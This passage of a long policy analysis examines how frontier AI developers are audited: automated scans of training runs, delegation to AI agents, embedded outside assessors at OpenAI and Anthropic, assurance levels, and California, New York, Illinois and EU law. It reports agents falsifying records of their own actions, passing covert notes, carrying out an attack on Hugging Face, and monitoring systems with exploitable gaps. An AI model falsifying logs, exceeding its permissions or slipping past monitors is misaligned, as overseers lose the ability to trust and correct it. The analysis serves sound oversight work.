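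Sending every team a questionnaire would have worked much worse than an automated scan of each run's settings and the grader's inputs. A team that knew its grader could see the reasoning would presumably have fixed the problem, so the teams that still had it would sincerely have answered that they didn't. Getting more replies would not have corrected this error. A scan doesn't depend on what the team believes. It can also cover runs that finished months ago, and a company can require new runs to pass it before they start.

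Redwood Research speculates that at Anthropic many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for keeping the reasoning hidden in all of them. A risk function could take responsibility for that and for the scan. Internal audit could then compare the list of scanned runs with the computing cluster's records, and submit a deliberately faulty run to see whether the scan stops it.

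Even a perfect scan would detect only direct grading of a model's reasoning. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which may pass on any habit of hiding things. Rewarding a model's final answers can also change how it reasons, even if the grader never sees the reasoning. The reviewer thinks both effects could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's accident.

### When the subordinate is an AI agent

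Many of the people an auditor would question now delegate their work to AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues call this process *handoff* and track it separately for research, the review of that research, and decisions. Handoff is complete when agents develop their own successors without human direction, work, review or approval.

Delegation to AI agents has gone furthest in the work itself. On a scale from zero (no AI involvement) to five (full autonomy), Anthropic rates more than 90% of its AI research and development at level three or above. At level three, agents do large pieces of work under close human direction. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each day of human labour. Agents also do most of the reviewing, and OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' coding sessions receive further review.

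People still make the important decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026, and the paper's summary treats this as a sign that agents are increasingly taking over safety assessments and deployment decisions. But an agent can lead an experiment without deciding whether to release anything. The companies also publish these numbers voluntarily and choose their own measures, so the numbers are hard to compare. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to set a common reporting standard.

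Their account of the incentives is more persuasive. Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80% of its session time waiting for a person. If the waiting stayed the same, even infinitely fast agents would speed up a session by a factor of only 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, while removing the waiting without changing the agents would speed it up by a factor of 1 / 0.2 = 5. A manager under pressure to go faster will therefore look first at the steps that need a person's approval.

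Those approvals are already under strain. Suppose checking an agent's work properly takes a tenth of the time the agent spent on it. At OpenAI's ratio, a researcher would need 5.7 × 0.1 = 0.57 of every working day for checking. If the ratio doubled, checking would take more than her whole working day. She could approve work without reading it or ask another agent to check it. Pistillo and colleagues quote a company's admission that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

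An auditor can more easily establish what an agent was told than what an employee was told. If the company keeps complete logs, she can look up whether an instruction was in the text the agent received, and so quickly distinguish an agent that never received it from one that received it and disobeyed. But the threat of discipline gives an agent no clear reason to comply, since it has no job or savings to lose. Testing may not reveal a misaligned agent either. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had trained to be misaligned. A second agent is a weak check on the first if both run on the same model, because they are likely to miss the same things.

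A company can still keep certain approvals out of the agents' reach by requiring a signature from a physical key, held by a named person, before anyone starts a large training run, deploys a model or weakens the monitoring of agents. An auditor could check this by having an agent try to start such a job without the key. The signature would prove that a person approved the job, but that person may have relied on a summary written by the agents whose work she was approving. Anthropic's policy addresses this danger in its recommendations for the industry, which call for very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, because the systems might have manipulated it. Anthropic does not commit to following this recommendation unilaterally.

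## Outside assessors working inside the developer

A company's internal auditors can read its logs and question its staff, but outsiders seldom see the auditors' findings. An *embedded assessor* is an outside evaluator who works within a developer with access to some internal systems, records and staff, and can often publish at least part of the results. Older industries have similar arrangements. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the United States nobody may slaughter animals for human food without a federal inspector present. The nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and bank examiners are continuously present at the largest banks. In AI the practice began in March 2026, when METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks.

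### What tests of a finished model miss

Most outside evaluators test a model through an API, the interface that lets other software send it requests and receive its answers. They can learn a lot about the model this way, but very little about whether its developers followed their own rules, because the model usually gives the same answers either way.

Bayes' theorem shows why running more tests doesn't help. For any test result,

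odds of compliance after the test = odds before × P(result | complied) / P(result | did not comply).

Suppose a developer requires a monitor on every agent working inside the company, and an evaluator wants to know whether the teams comply. The model she queries answers the same way whether or not they do, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If she was 80% confident that they comply before the test, she will still be 80% confident after a million queries.

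Some breaches, such as letting a grader see a model's reasoning, can change the model without leaving a visible trace in the finished version. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their overseers, therefore wants outsiders to assess the training run as well as the finished model. They would examine training data, rewards, *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved during training) and the developer's response to warning signs. That response would reveal the most about the developer's staff, because an assessor could find out who saw a warning, whom they told, and whether training continued in the meantime.

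METR's visit to Anthropic shows the advantage of working inside the developer. METR's researcher tested part of the system that monitors Anthropic's agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator with only API access would not have encountered that system.

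### The September pledges

In September 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded assessors. He promised them ongoing access, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions similar to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Under his proposal, a developer could remove information such as security details and commercial secrets from the assessors' reports, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable.

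Altman responded on 12 September by pledging that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The phrase is vague because employees have very different levels of access. A recruiter at OpenAI, for example, presumably can't open the training code. Charnock and colleagues propose a more exact standard, under which assessors get the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments or, for some work, as senior alignment researchers. They also propose that assessors get anything else they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them.

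Both chief executives depend on other people to keep these pledges. Lawyers write the agreements, security staff decide what a visitor's laptop can open, and managers decide who has time for an interview. Each has sensible reasons to allow a little less than their chief executive promised, and the combined effect can be large even if none means to undermine him.

Musk and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have expressed general support for embedded assessments, but this doesn't commit their companies to hosting any. Anthropic has continued to work with METR. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, that was done in partnership with Anthropic. METR also had access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. Neither is evidence that a team with ongoing access has moved into Anthropic's offices.

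### The pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried a limited form of embedded access before Altman made his pledge. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. The pilot seems to have been separate from their six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which focused on what the agents had done.

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that researchers from METR and Redwood Research could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers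 had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was published on 22 October. OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood Research could not disclose on their own authority what it had removed, although they expected more transparency in future. They had agreed to these terms in advance. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they said the pilot was never meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public.

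The pilot was useful to OpenAI, which learned of weaknesses before anyone is known to have exploited them, but it gives outsiders much less assurance. A reader of the summary can't tell whether the 61 pages describe a team that ignored a rule or one that never received it, or whether they discuss the staff at all. The researchers also examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it, so the summary's description was three months out of date when it appeared.

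The researchers could check the fixes on a return visit with little effort, because they already know the system and could repeat the tests that had worked before. They would also learn something about the teams responsible, since a fix applied in one place and forgotten in another suggests that nobody has a full list of where the system runs.

### The November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessments would support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. Each assessor has different terms, but they can get checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with staff, depending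 on what each assessment needs.

METR is to carry out two assessments. One will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run. It sets its own priorities within those limits. According to Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), a preliminary agreement covers the other assessment, which is of OpenAI's monitors.

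The largest run may produce the most capable model, so it is a sensible place to look for dangerous behaviour, but it is a poor place to look for a careless team. In July, OpenAI's monitors were missing from its hacking tests but were in place for most of its largest runs. An assessor checking whether teams follow the monitoring rules would also examine small runs and experiments that few people at the company know about.

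Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI models, will review the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment in the later stages of training, and look for gaps or improvements. Its access is limited to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce could learn from these materials that a test is too weak, but it would have more trouble finding out that staff had skipped a test unless the documents recorded the omission.

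Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model. Its researchers will use its software to monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If he is right, the work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire would be helping the training teams rather than checking whether they obey their instructions.

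### Apollo's terms

Apollo's agreement is the best one to examine closely, because it has made many of the terms public. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that comes to roughly 100 person-weeks, compared with six in the summer pilot. They will assess four claims about *subversion*, which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

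1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding evaluations and *red teaming* (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while in use inside OpenAI.
4. If a model planned it, the reasoning would be detectable.

These are claims about models, so Apollo could confirm all of them without finding out whether any team followed policy. But it will have to use records that the teams keep, and it may notice failures to follow policy as it does. To check what training rewarded, for instance, it will get training data, relevant code, records of when staff intervened in training, and models' reasoning alongside the rewards they received. With those materials, it might well have discovered that graders were seeing the reasoning of OpenAI's models.

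The claim about internal use is much harder to check. Apollo will see behaviour that the monitors flagged, but a team that ran its agents without a monitor would have no flags, just like a team whose agents behaved perfectly. A high reported coverage figure does not rule this out, even one like OpenAI's, which Charnock and colleagues note once reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. To find unmonitored runs, Apollo would need the cluster's full list of jobs.

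Even good records can't prove that something has never happened. If an assessor finds no attempts in n randomly chosen transcripts, she can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

3 / n.

After 30,000 clean transcripts, the rate could still be almost 1 in 10,000. Across ten million transcripts, that would allow up to 1,000 attempts.

The agreement also limits Apollo to particular models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If a similar agreement had covered only July 2026, the assessors would have seen the attack on Hugging Face, but not the notes that agents left for each other in May or the 27 June advice to let the run continue. They could have described what the agents did without learning that staff had received warnings for weeks.

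OpenAI may also withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or creates a security risk, or to protect intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will list the questions it could not assess, so readers should know where some of the gaps are.

Staff interviews come with stricter conditions. Apollo may speak only to authorised employees, whom OpenAI selects, although Apollo can suggest names. In a hypothetical department of 200 people, suppose five know that a team switched off a monitor. Apollo would have about a 41% chance of meeting at least one of them if it interviewed 20 people at random, but no chance if OpenAI drew up the list and left off all five. OpenAI could do this unintentionally, because a manager looking for good interviewees will probably pick senior people who explain things clearly, and they may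 know less about shortcuts than the engineers on call at night.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that an employee who isn't on the list can still approach Apollo, but Apollo then has to involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. This condition mostly protects deliberate wrongdoing, because an engineer whose manager told her to ignore a rule has good reason not to let the company know she wants to talk. It does less to hide honest ignorance, since an approved interviewee who has never heard of a rule will readily describe how she works, and Apollo can spot the breach.

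Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides a *written attestation*, a formal statement by a company or officer that a fact is true, for which others can hold them to account. For example, if an approved engineer tells Apollo that her team ran agents without a monitor for a weekend, Apollo can look for that weekend's jobs in the records and publish what it finds. If it doesn't have those records, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

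This rule could help inside the company, because someone with authority has to find out what happened that weekend to answer the request, and OpenAI's leaders can't easily claim afterwards that nobody told them. If OpenAI attests that the monitor was running, logs showing that it wasn't would be strong evidence against whoever signed. A refusal is much harder to interpret, because the engineer may have been mistaken.

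Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and how detectable subversion is. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but again not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them, a clear improvement on the summer pilot. But almost any detailed account of a team's mistake includes confidential information, such as how an internal system works. Apollo might report that oversight of one training run was inadequate, while the part showing whether the team had received any instructions stays private.

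### Whether this is employee-like access

Several safety researchers say OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She also said that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. This may be the most serious omission for checking subordinate teams, because messages may show that a team knew about a policy and decided to ignore it, which the policy document itself can't show.

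Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He may hold a grudge, but he knows the subject well because he was OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR proposed in October. METR had written that assessors would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

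OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can use a set procedure to get statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

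The critics are right that assessors who can speak only to approved staff and read none of their messages do not have access much like an employee's, as Altman pledged. But he did not promise to provide that access by November, and OpenAI calls this a first phase, so he may still keep his word. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the choice of assessors but insists that the commitment remains unmet. It is hard to tell from outside who narrowed the terms. Altman may never have meant the pledge literally, or his lawyers and security staff may have decided that they could not carry it out safely.

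OpenAI has some reason to withhold access to Slack in particular. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that message channels mix safety discussions with personal information and commercial strategy, and that staff may move sensitive conversations elsewhere once they know an assessor is reading. Narrower access would avoid some of these problems. The assessor could choose an incident and request every message about it from the people on call. OpenAI's lawyers could remove unrelated material but would have to record each removal.

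### The seven design questions

In September, before OpenAI announced its agreements, Charnock and colleagues published a paper setting out seven questions that a developer and an assessor should settle before they begin. The table compares their recommendations with some of the arrangements so far.

| Question | Recommendation | Arrangements so far |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, their permissions and security controls, and model alignment | Apollo examines four claims about subversion. METR examines one large training run |
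| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as comparable employees | Apollo gets code, data and checkpoints, but OpenAI selects the interviewees |
| How long does it last? | Continuously | METR spent three weeks at Anthropic. Apollo gets four months at OpenAI |
| When does it take place? | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents | METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack afterwards |
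| What terms govern it? | Agreed access rights, security rules, independence and legal protection | OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or commercial reasons |
| What becomes public? | A detailed report at least every quarter | The summer pilot at OpenAI produced a summary. Apollo plans two reports |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board or another oversight body | METR's public report on its Anthropic pilot describes no formal route |

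Assessments differ most in how long they last. A fixed period is easier to plan, but an assessor may find something important in the last week and run out of time to investigate it. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research planned for two days on site but needed six, and they got the extra days only because OpenAI agreed to further visits. Companies can also choose when to invite assessors, and may be more willing to invite them when they expect good results.

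A continuous presence also makes surprise checks practical. International nuclear inspectors and food safety officials make unannounced visits, but an AI developer would struggle to vet an unexpected visitor and set up a laptop within an hour. An assessor who already has a desk and an account could ask at any time for a list of currently running jobs and check which ones had monitors, without giving the team time to fix problems first.

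Assessors who stay a long time may become friendly with the people they assess. Moving assessors between companies would help, but each newcomer would have to learn the systems from the beginning. Charnock et al. suggest having the assessors' colleagues outside the developer review the findings from time to time.

The question about serious concerns may matter most when a subordinate team is at fault. Suppose an assessor had been at OpenAI on 27 June and had heard the on-call staff advise that stopping the ExploitGym run was unnecessary. Telling them she disagreed might have achieved nothing. To be useful, she would have needed permission to report her concern to someone above them the same day, perhaps to the Safety and Security Committee, which the paper names as a possible recipient. The paper also recommends that assessors eventually be able to report especially serious concerns to a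 government body if the company's own oversight has failed.

### The four assurance levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust and how much of the company she examines.

At AAL-1, the lowest level, auditors can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. An outside team that tests an unreleased model and accepts the developer's description of its safeguards would be working at about this level. The report recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced AI.

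At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the whole company. An auditor checking a rule about monitors would examine the cluster's records instead of asking the head of research whether staff follow the rule. The report treats AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

At AAL-3, auditors would assume even less and would cover the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. Only AAL-4 would rule out serious deception by the company. The report calls for research and trials to make both levels feasible.

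Apollo's assessment appears to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Apollo's access to training records goes well beyond what an ordinary API test provides. But the assessment covers only one kind of risk, and OpenAI chooses the interviewees and may have to confirm what they say. METR's alignment assessment also combines deep access with a narrow scope. The summer pilot gave researchers deep access too, but to a single system.

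A subordinate team can also deceive the company's leaders. An AAL-1 auditor will then repeat the leaders' honest mistakes. An AAL-2 auditor is more likely to catch the team, because she compares its account with records it doesn't control.

Records can also have gaps. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because some environments had reset or ended early. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques that falsified the record of their own actions. The investigators also had far too much material to read, with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, and they gave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. More access would not have solved that problem unless they also had more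 people to review the material.

Brundage and colleagues also want assessors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Under that rule, some findings of the summer pilot might have lapsed as soon as OpenAI expanded its monitoring system, and readers in October would have known not to rely on them.

### Payment, dependence and confidentiality

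Companies usually pay their own financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to avoid upsetting them. METR avoids part of this problem by not accepting payment for its risk assessments, although companies do give it access and free use of their models (*tokens*). That help can be valuable, since the AI-assisted analysis in the Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of model access.

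An unpaid assessor may still want the developer to invite it back. Let V be the value to the assessor of future access. The advantage of writing a mild report is then

(chance of another invitation after a mild report − chance after a harsh one) × V.

Refusing payment lowers V but doesn't reduce it to zero, because an organisation that studies the most advanced models still needs access to them. A long agreement that the developer can't cancel over an unwelcome finding would help more, because the two chances would be equal while it lasts.

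Apollo Research says it excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer. This rule covers an employee who owns shares, but it doesn't reduce Apollo's own interest in a second pilot. Goodfire is in a more awkward position. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it knows that another offer might follow.

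Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors, and propose standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's four sets of terms show why standard ones would help. OpenAI may have good reasons to give each assessor different access, but outsiders can't tell whether an assessor accepted narrower terms because its task required less access or because it wanted the work.

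Developers worry that assessors will take trade secrets to a rival, so they limit what assessors can see and carry away. Cooling-off periods could reduce that risk, and Charnock and colleagues point out that an assessor under strict restrictions might pose less of one than an employee, who may be able to go straight to a competitor. Confidentiality can also make a true finding less convincing by removing the evidence for it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public facts, though not for its conclusions, and it removed some supporting context without marking every omission.

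Developers also have to consider that an assessor's records may be used against them in court. After the bank Capital One suffered a data breach, a federal court ordered it to hand over the report of the security consultant it had hired to investigate. California sued OpenAI the same day OpenAI announced its four agreements, and notes of an engineer's conversation with Apollo could be useful evidence in such a case. OpenAI's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer few interviews and carefully worded attestations, even if nobody at the company is trying to hide a broken commitment. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors agree to tell the developer about any legal demand for their records, where the law allows it, and ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential.

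## Laws that make companies answer for their teams

Apollo and METR work inside OpenAI at its invitation and on terms it agreed to. A law can require an unwilling company to answer questions. Since 2025, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have begun to turn developers' published safety rules into legal duties. In California and New York, a company can break the law because of something one of its teams did without the company's leaders knowing.

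### How companies kept the 2023 commitments

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined the following year. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting what the models could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the companies kept these commitments.

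The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the original wording, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They answered each question for all 16 companies. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 contained enough evidence. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, partly so that each company controlled its own score.

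The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 questions), and Apple scored lowest, at 13% (four questions). Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, because the researchers couldn't see what the companies did. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and got no points for them. A security team has good reason not to explain how it would detect theft. The commitment on weights also makes little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models. Scores can also be too high, since a company that published a convincing policy on access to its weights could get the point even if its engineers ignored the policy.

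Nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments or tell the public how companies were carrying them out. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what would count as keeping them, fit each company's business, and require a public report, for example after six months.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page agreement with four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them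 again. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings.

The accord is better designed than the 2023 commitments because it assigns checking to particular groups. But it is not legally enforceable, and Trump called it only "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who checks it and, to a large extent, how.

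Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to have" the board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the standards exist. She could use the month to learn the company's systems, but if she helps write the standards, she will later be auditing her own work.

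A company that breaks a voluntary promise can still be sued under general consumer law, as OpenAI has been in California. The newer AI laws apply more directly.

### What the binding rules require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places most duties on *large frontier developers*. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

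New York took most of the wording of its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) from California's law. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely tracking the other two laws but adding a compulsory outside audit.

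The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice gives developers a recognised way to comply.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company state? | A public safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail", plus a filing on owners and contacts | A public safety framework, and a report with each new model | Under the code, a framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office |
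| Must it follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | It must implement the framework | Yes, if it signed the code |
| Internal use | The framework must cover it. The state gets summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | The same | The framework must cover it | Model reports describe it. A model that never reaches the market may fall outside the Act |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year | No general audit. The code calls for outside evaluation of many models |
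| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle serious risks, and an anonymous channel | No section in the Act. General state law applies | Protection and confidential channels | The EU's general whistleblower directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
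| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The California and New York statutes both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company does not have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use, such as the research prototype behind most of the damage at Hugging Face. It must still send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services and is exempt from public records requests. A company that does few assessments will have little to include in the summary, although its framework must explain how it assesses these risks.

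The European rules apply earlier in development. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, quotes guidance that a model's life begins with its main training run. Developers must assess the model's risks continuously from that point. The template includes a quick evaluation before new teams get access to a model, before the model gets new tools, and before it runs important internal operations. A team that obtained early access without telling anyone would have skipped this evaluation, and an auditor could notice that the dated test was missing.

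### Liability when only the team is at fault

California and New York both require a large developer to follow its framework and prohibit it from making materially false or misleading statements about how it does so. Only the prohibition on false or misleading statements has a good-faith exception, which covers statements that were honest and reasonable in the circumstances.

Suppose a company's framework promises a monitor on every hacking test, and one team runs a test without it. If the chief executive knew this and announced full compliance, the company breached both duties. If she had checked properly and the team had deceived her, the company could defend her statement, but it still failed to follow its framework. If she had never asked anyone, her belief may have been honest but unreasonable. The state can establish that the company broke its framework without proving whether the chief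 executive lied, the team disobeyed or nobody passed on the rule.

New York's Act lets a developer argue that someone else may be responsible for harm from a serious incident. A developer whose contractor left a test environment open to the internet would no doubt make this argument. It would help the developer defend against a claim over the damage, but the Act does not list it as an excuse for failing to follow the framework.

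The laws also give companies a reason to pass bad news up to executives. California gives developers 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* after discovering it. New York will give them 72 hours after they learn enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. American courts often treat what an employee learns on the job as something the company knows. The deadline could therefore start to run when an on-call engineer learns of the problem, before any executive has heard of it.

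The definition of an incident is narrow, though. Most of it concerns deaths, injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and no public account links the attack on Hugging Face to any such harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions during a test of hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether this qualifies. If the attack counted and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, California's deadline was 4 August. New York's deadline would have been 23 July if its rule had been in force.

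A $1 million fine is small for these companies. One with $500 million in annual revenue earns that much in about 18 hours, and one with $50 billion earns it in about ten minutes. The European maximum for the larger company would be $1.5 billion. California's statute doesn't specify how courts should count violations. If a team left the monitor off during 1,000 tests, the maximum fine could be $1 million if courts counted one violation, or $1 billion if they counted 1,000.

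The state also has to find out about the breach. California and New York will depend mostly on the company's own reports, incidents that become public, and employees who come forward. Illinois also requires developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year, which neither of the other states does (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill also covers auditors' access and the publication of results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). An outside auditor with a right to see records would be better placed than a state attorney general to notice that a team had never received a rule.

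Californians would have learned little from any of this about the Pentagon's use of Claude. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

### Which employees the law protects

California's whistleblower rules mainly protect *covered employees*, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the Act, or sign contracts that prevent such reports. If an employee sues and shows that her report probably contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

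Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel for complaints. The company must give anyone who complains a monthly update, and must share the complaints and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except with those accused of wrongdoing in the complaint. This makes it harder for directors to claim that they weren't told about a problem.

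The responders on call at OpenAI on 27 June would probably have counted as covered employees. An engineer who builds training tasks might not, but she could rely on California's general whistleblower law if she reported a breach. Staff at a contractor such as Irregular have weaker protection because the section protects a frontier developer's own employees.

The section also lists who may receive a protected report: the state attorney general, a federal authority, one of the employee's managers, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The list omits outside assessors, so an OpenAI employee who tells Apollo privately that her team ignored a rule may have less protection than if she told the attorney general, even though Apollo would understand the technical details sooner.

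Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois law also creates confidential channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the law's internal reporting duties stronger than California's.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but largely lets the company decide what the framework promises. OpenAI describes its own approach to the most serious risks in its Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025, but its official framework under SB 53 is a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. That document also serves as the public summary of the framework OpenAI needs under the European code. OpenAI writes that it designed the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "baseline legal requirements", and that the Preparedness Framework covers practices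 that go beyond them.

The legal document is broader than the 2025 Preparedness Framework in two respects. Following the statute, it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the framework concentrates on thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also includes large-scale manipulation of the public, which OpenAI dropped from the framework's tracked risks in 2025.

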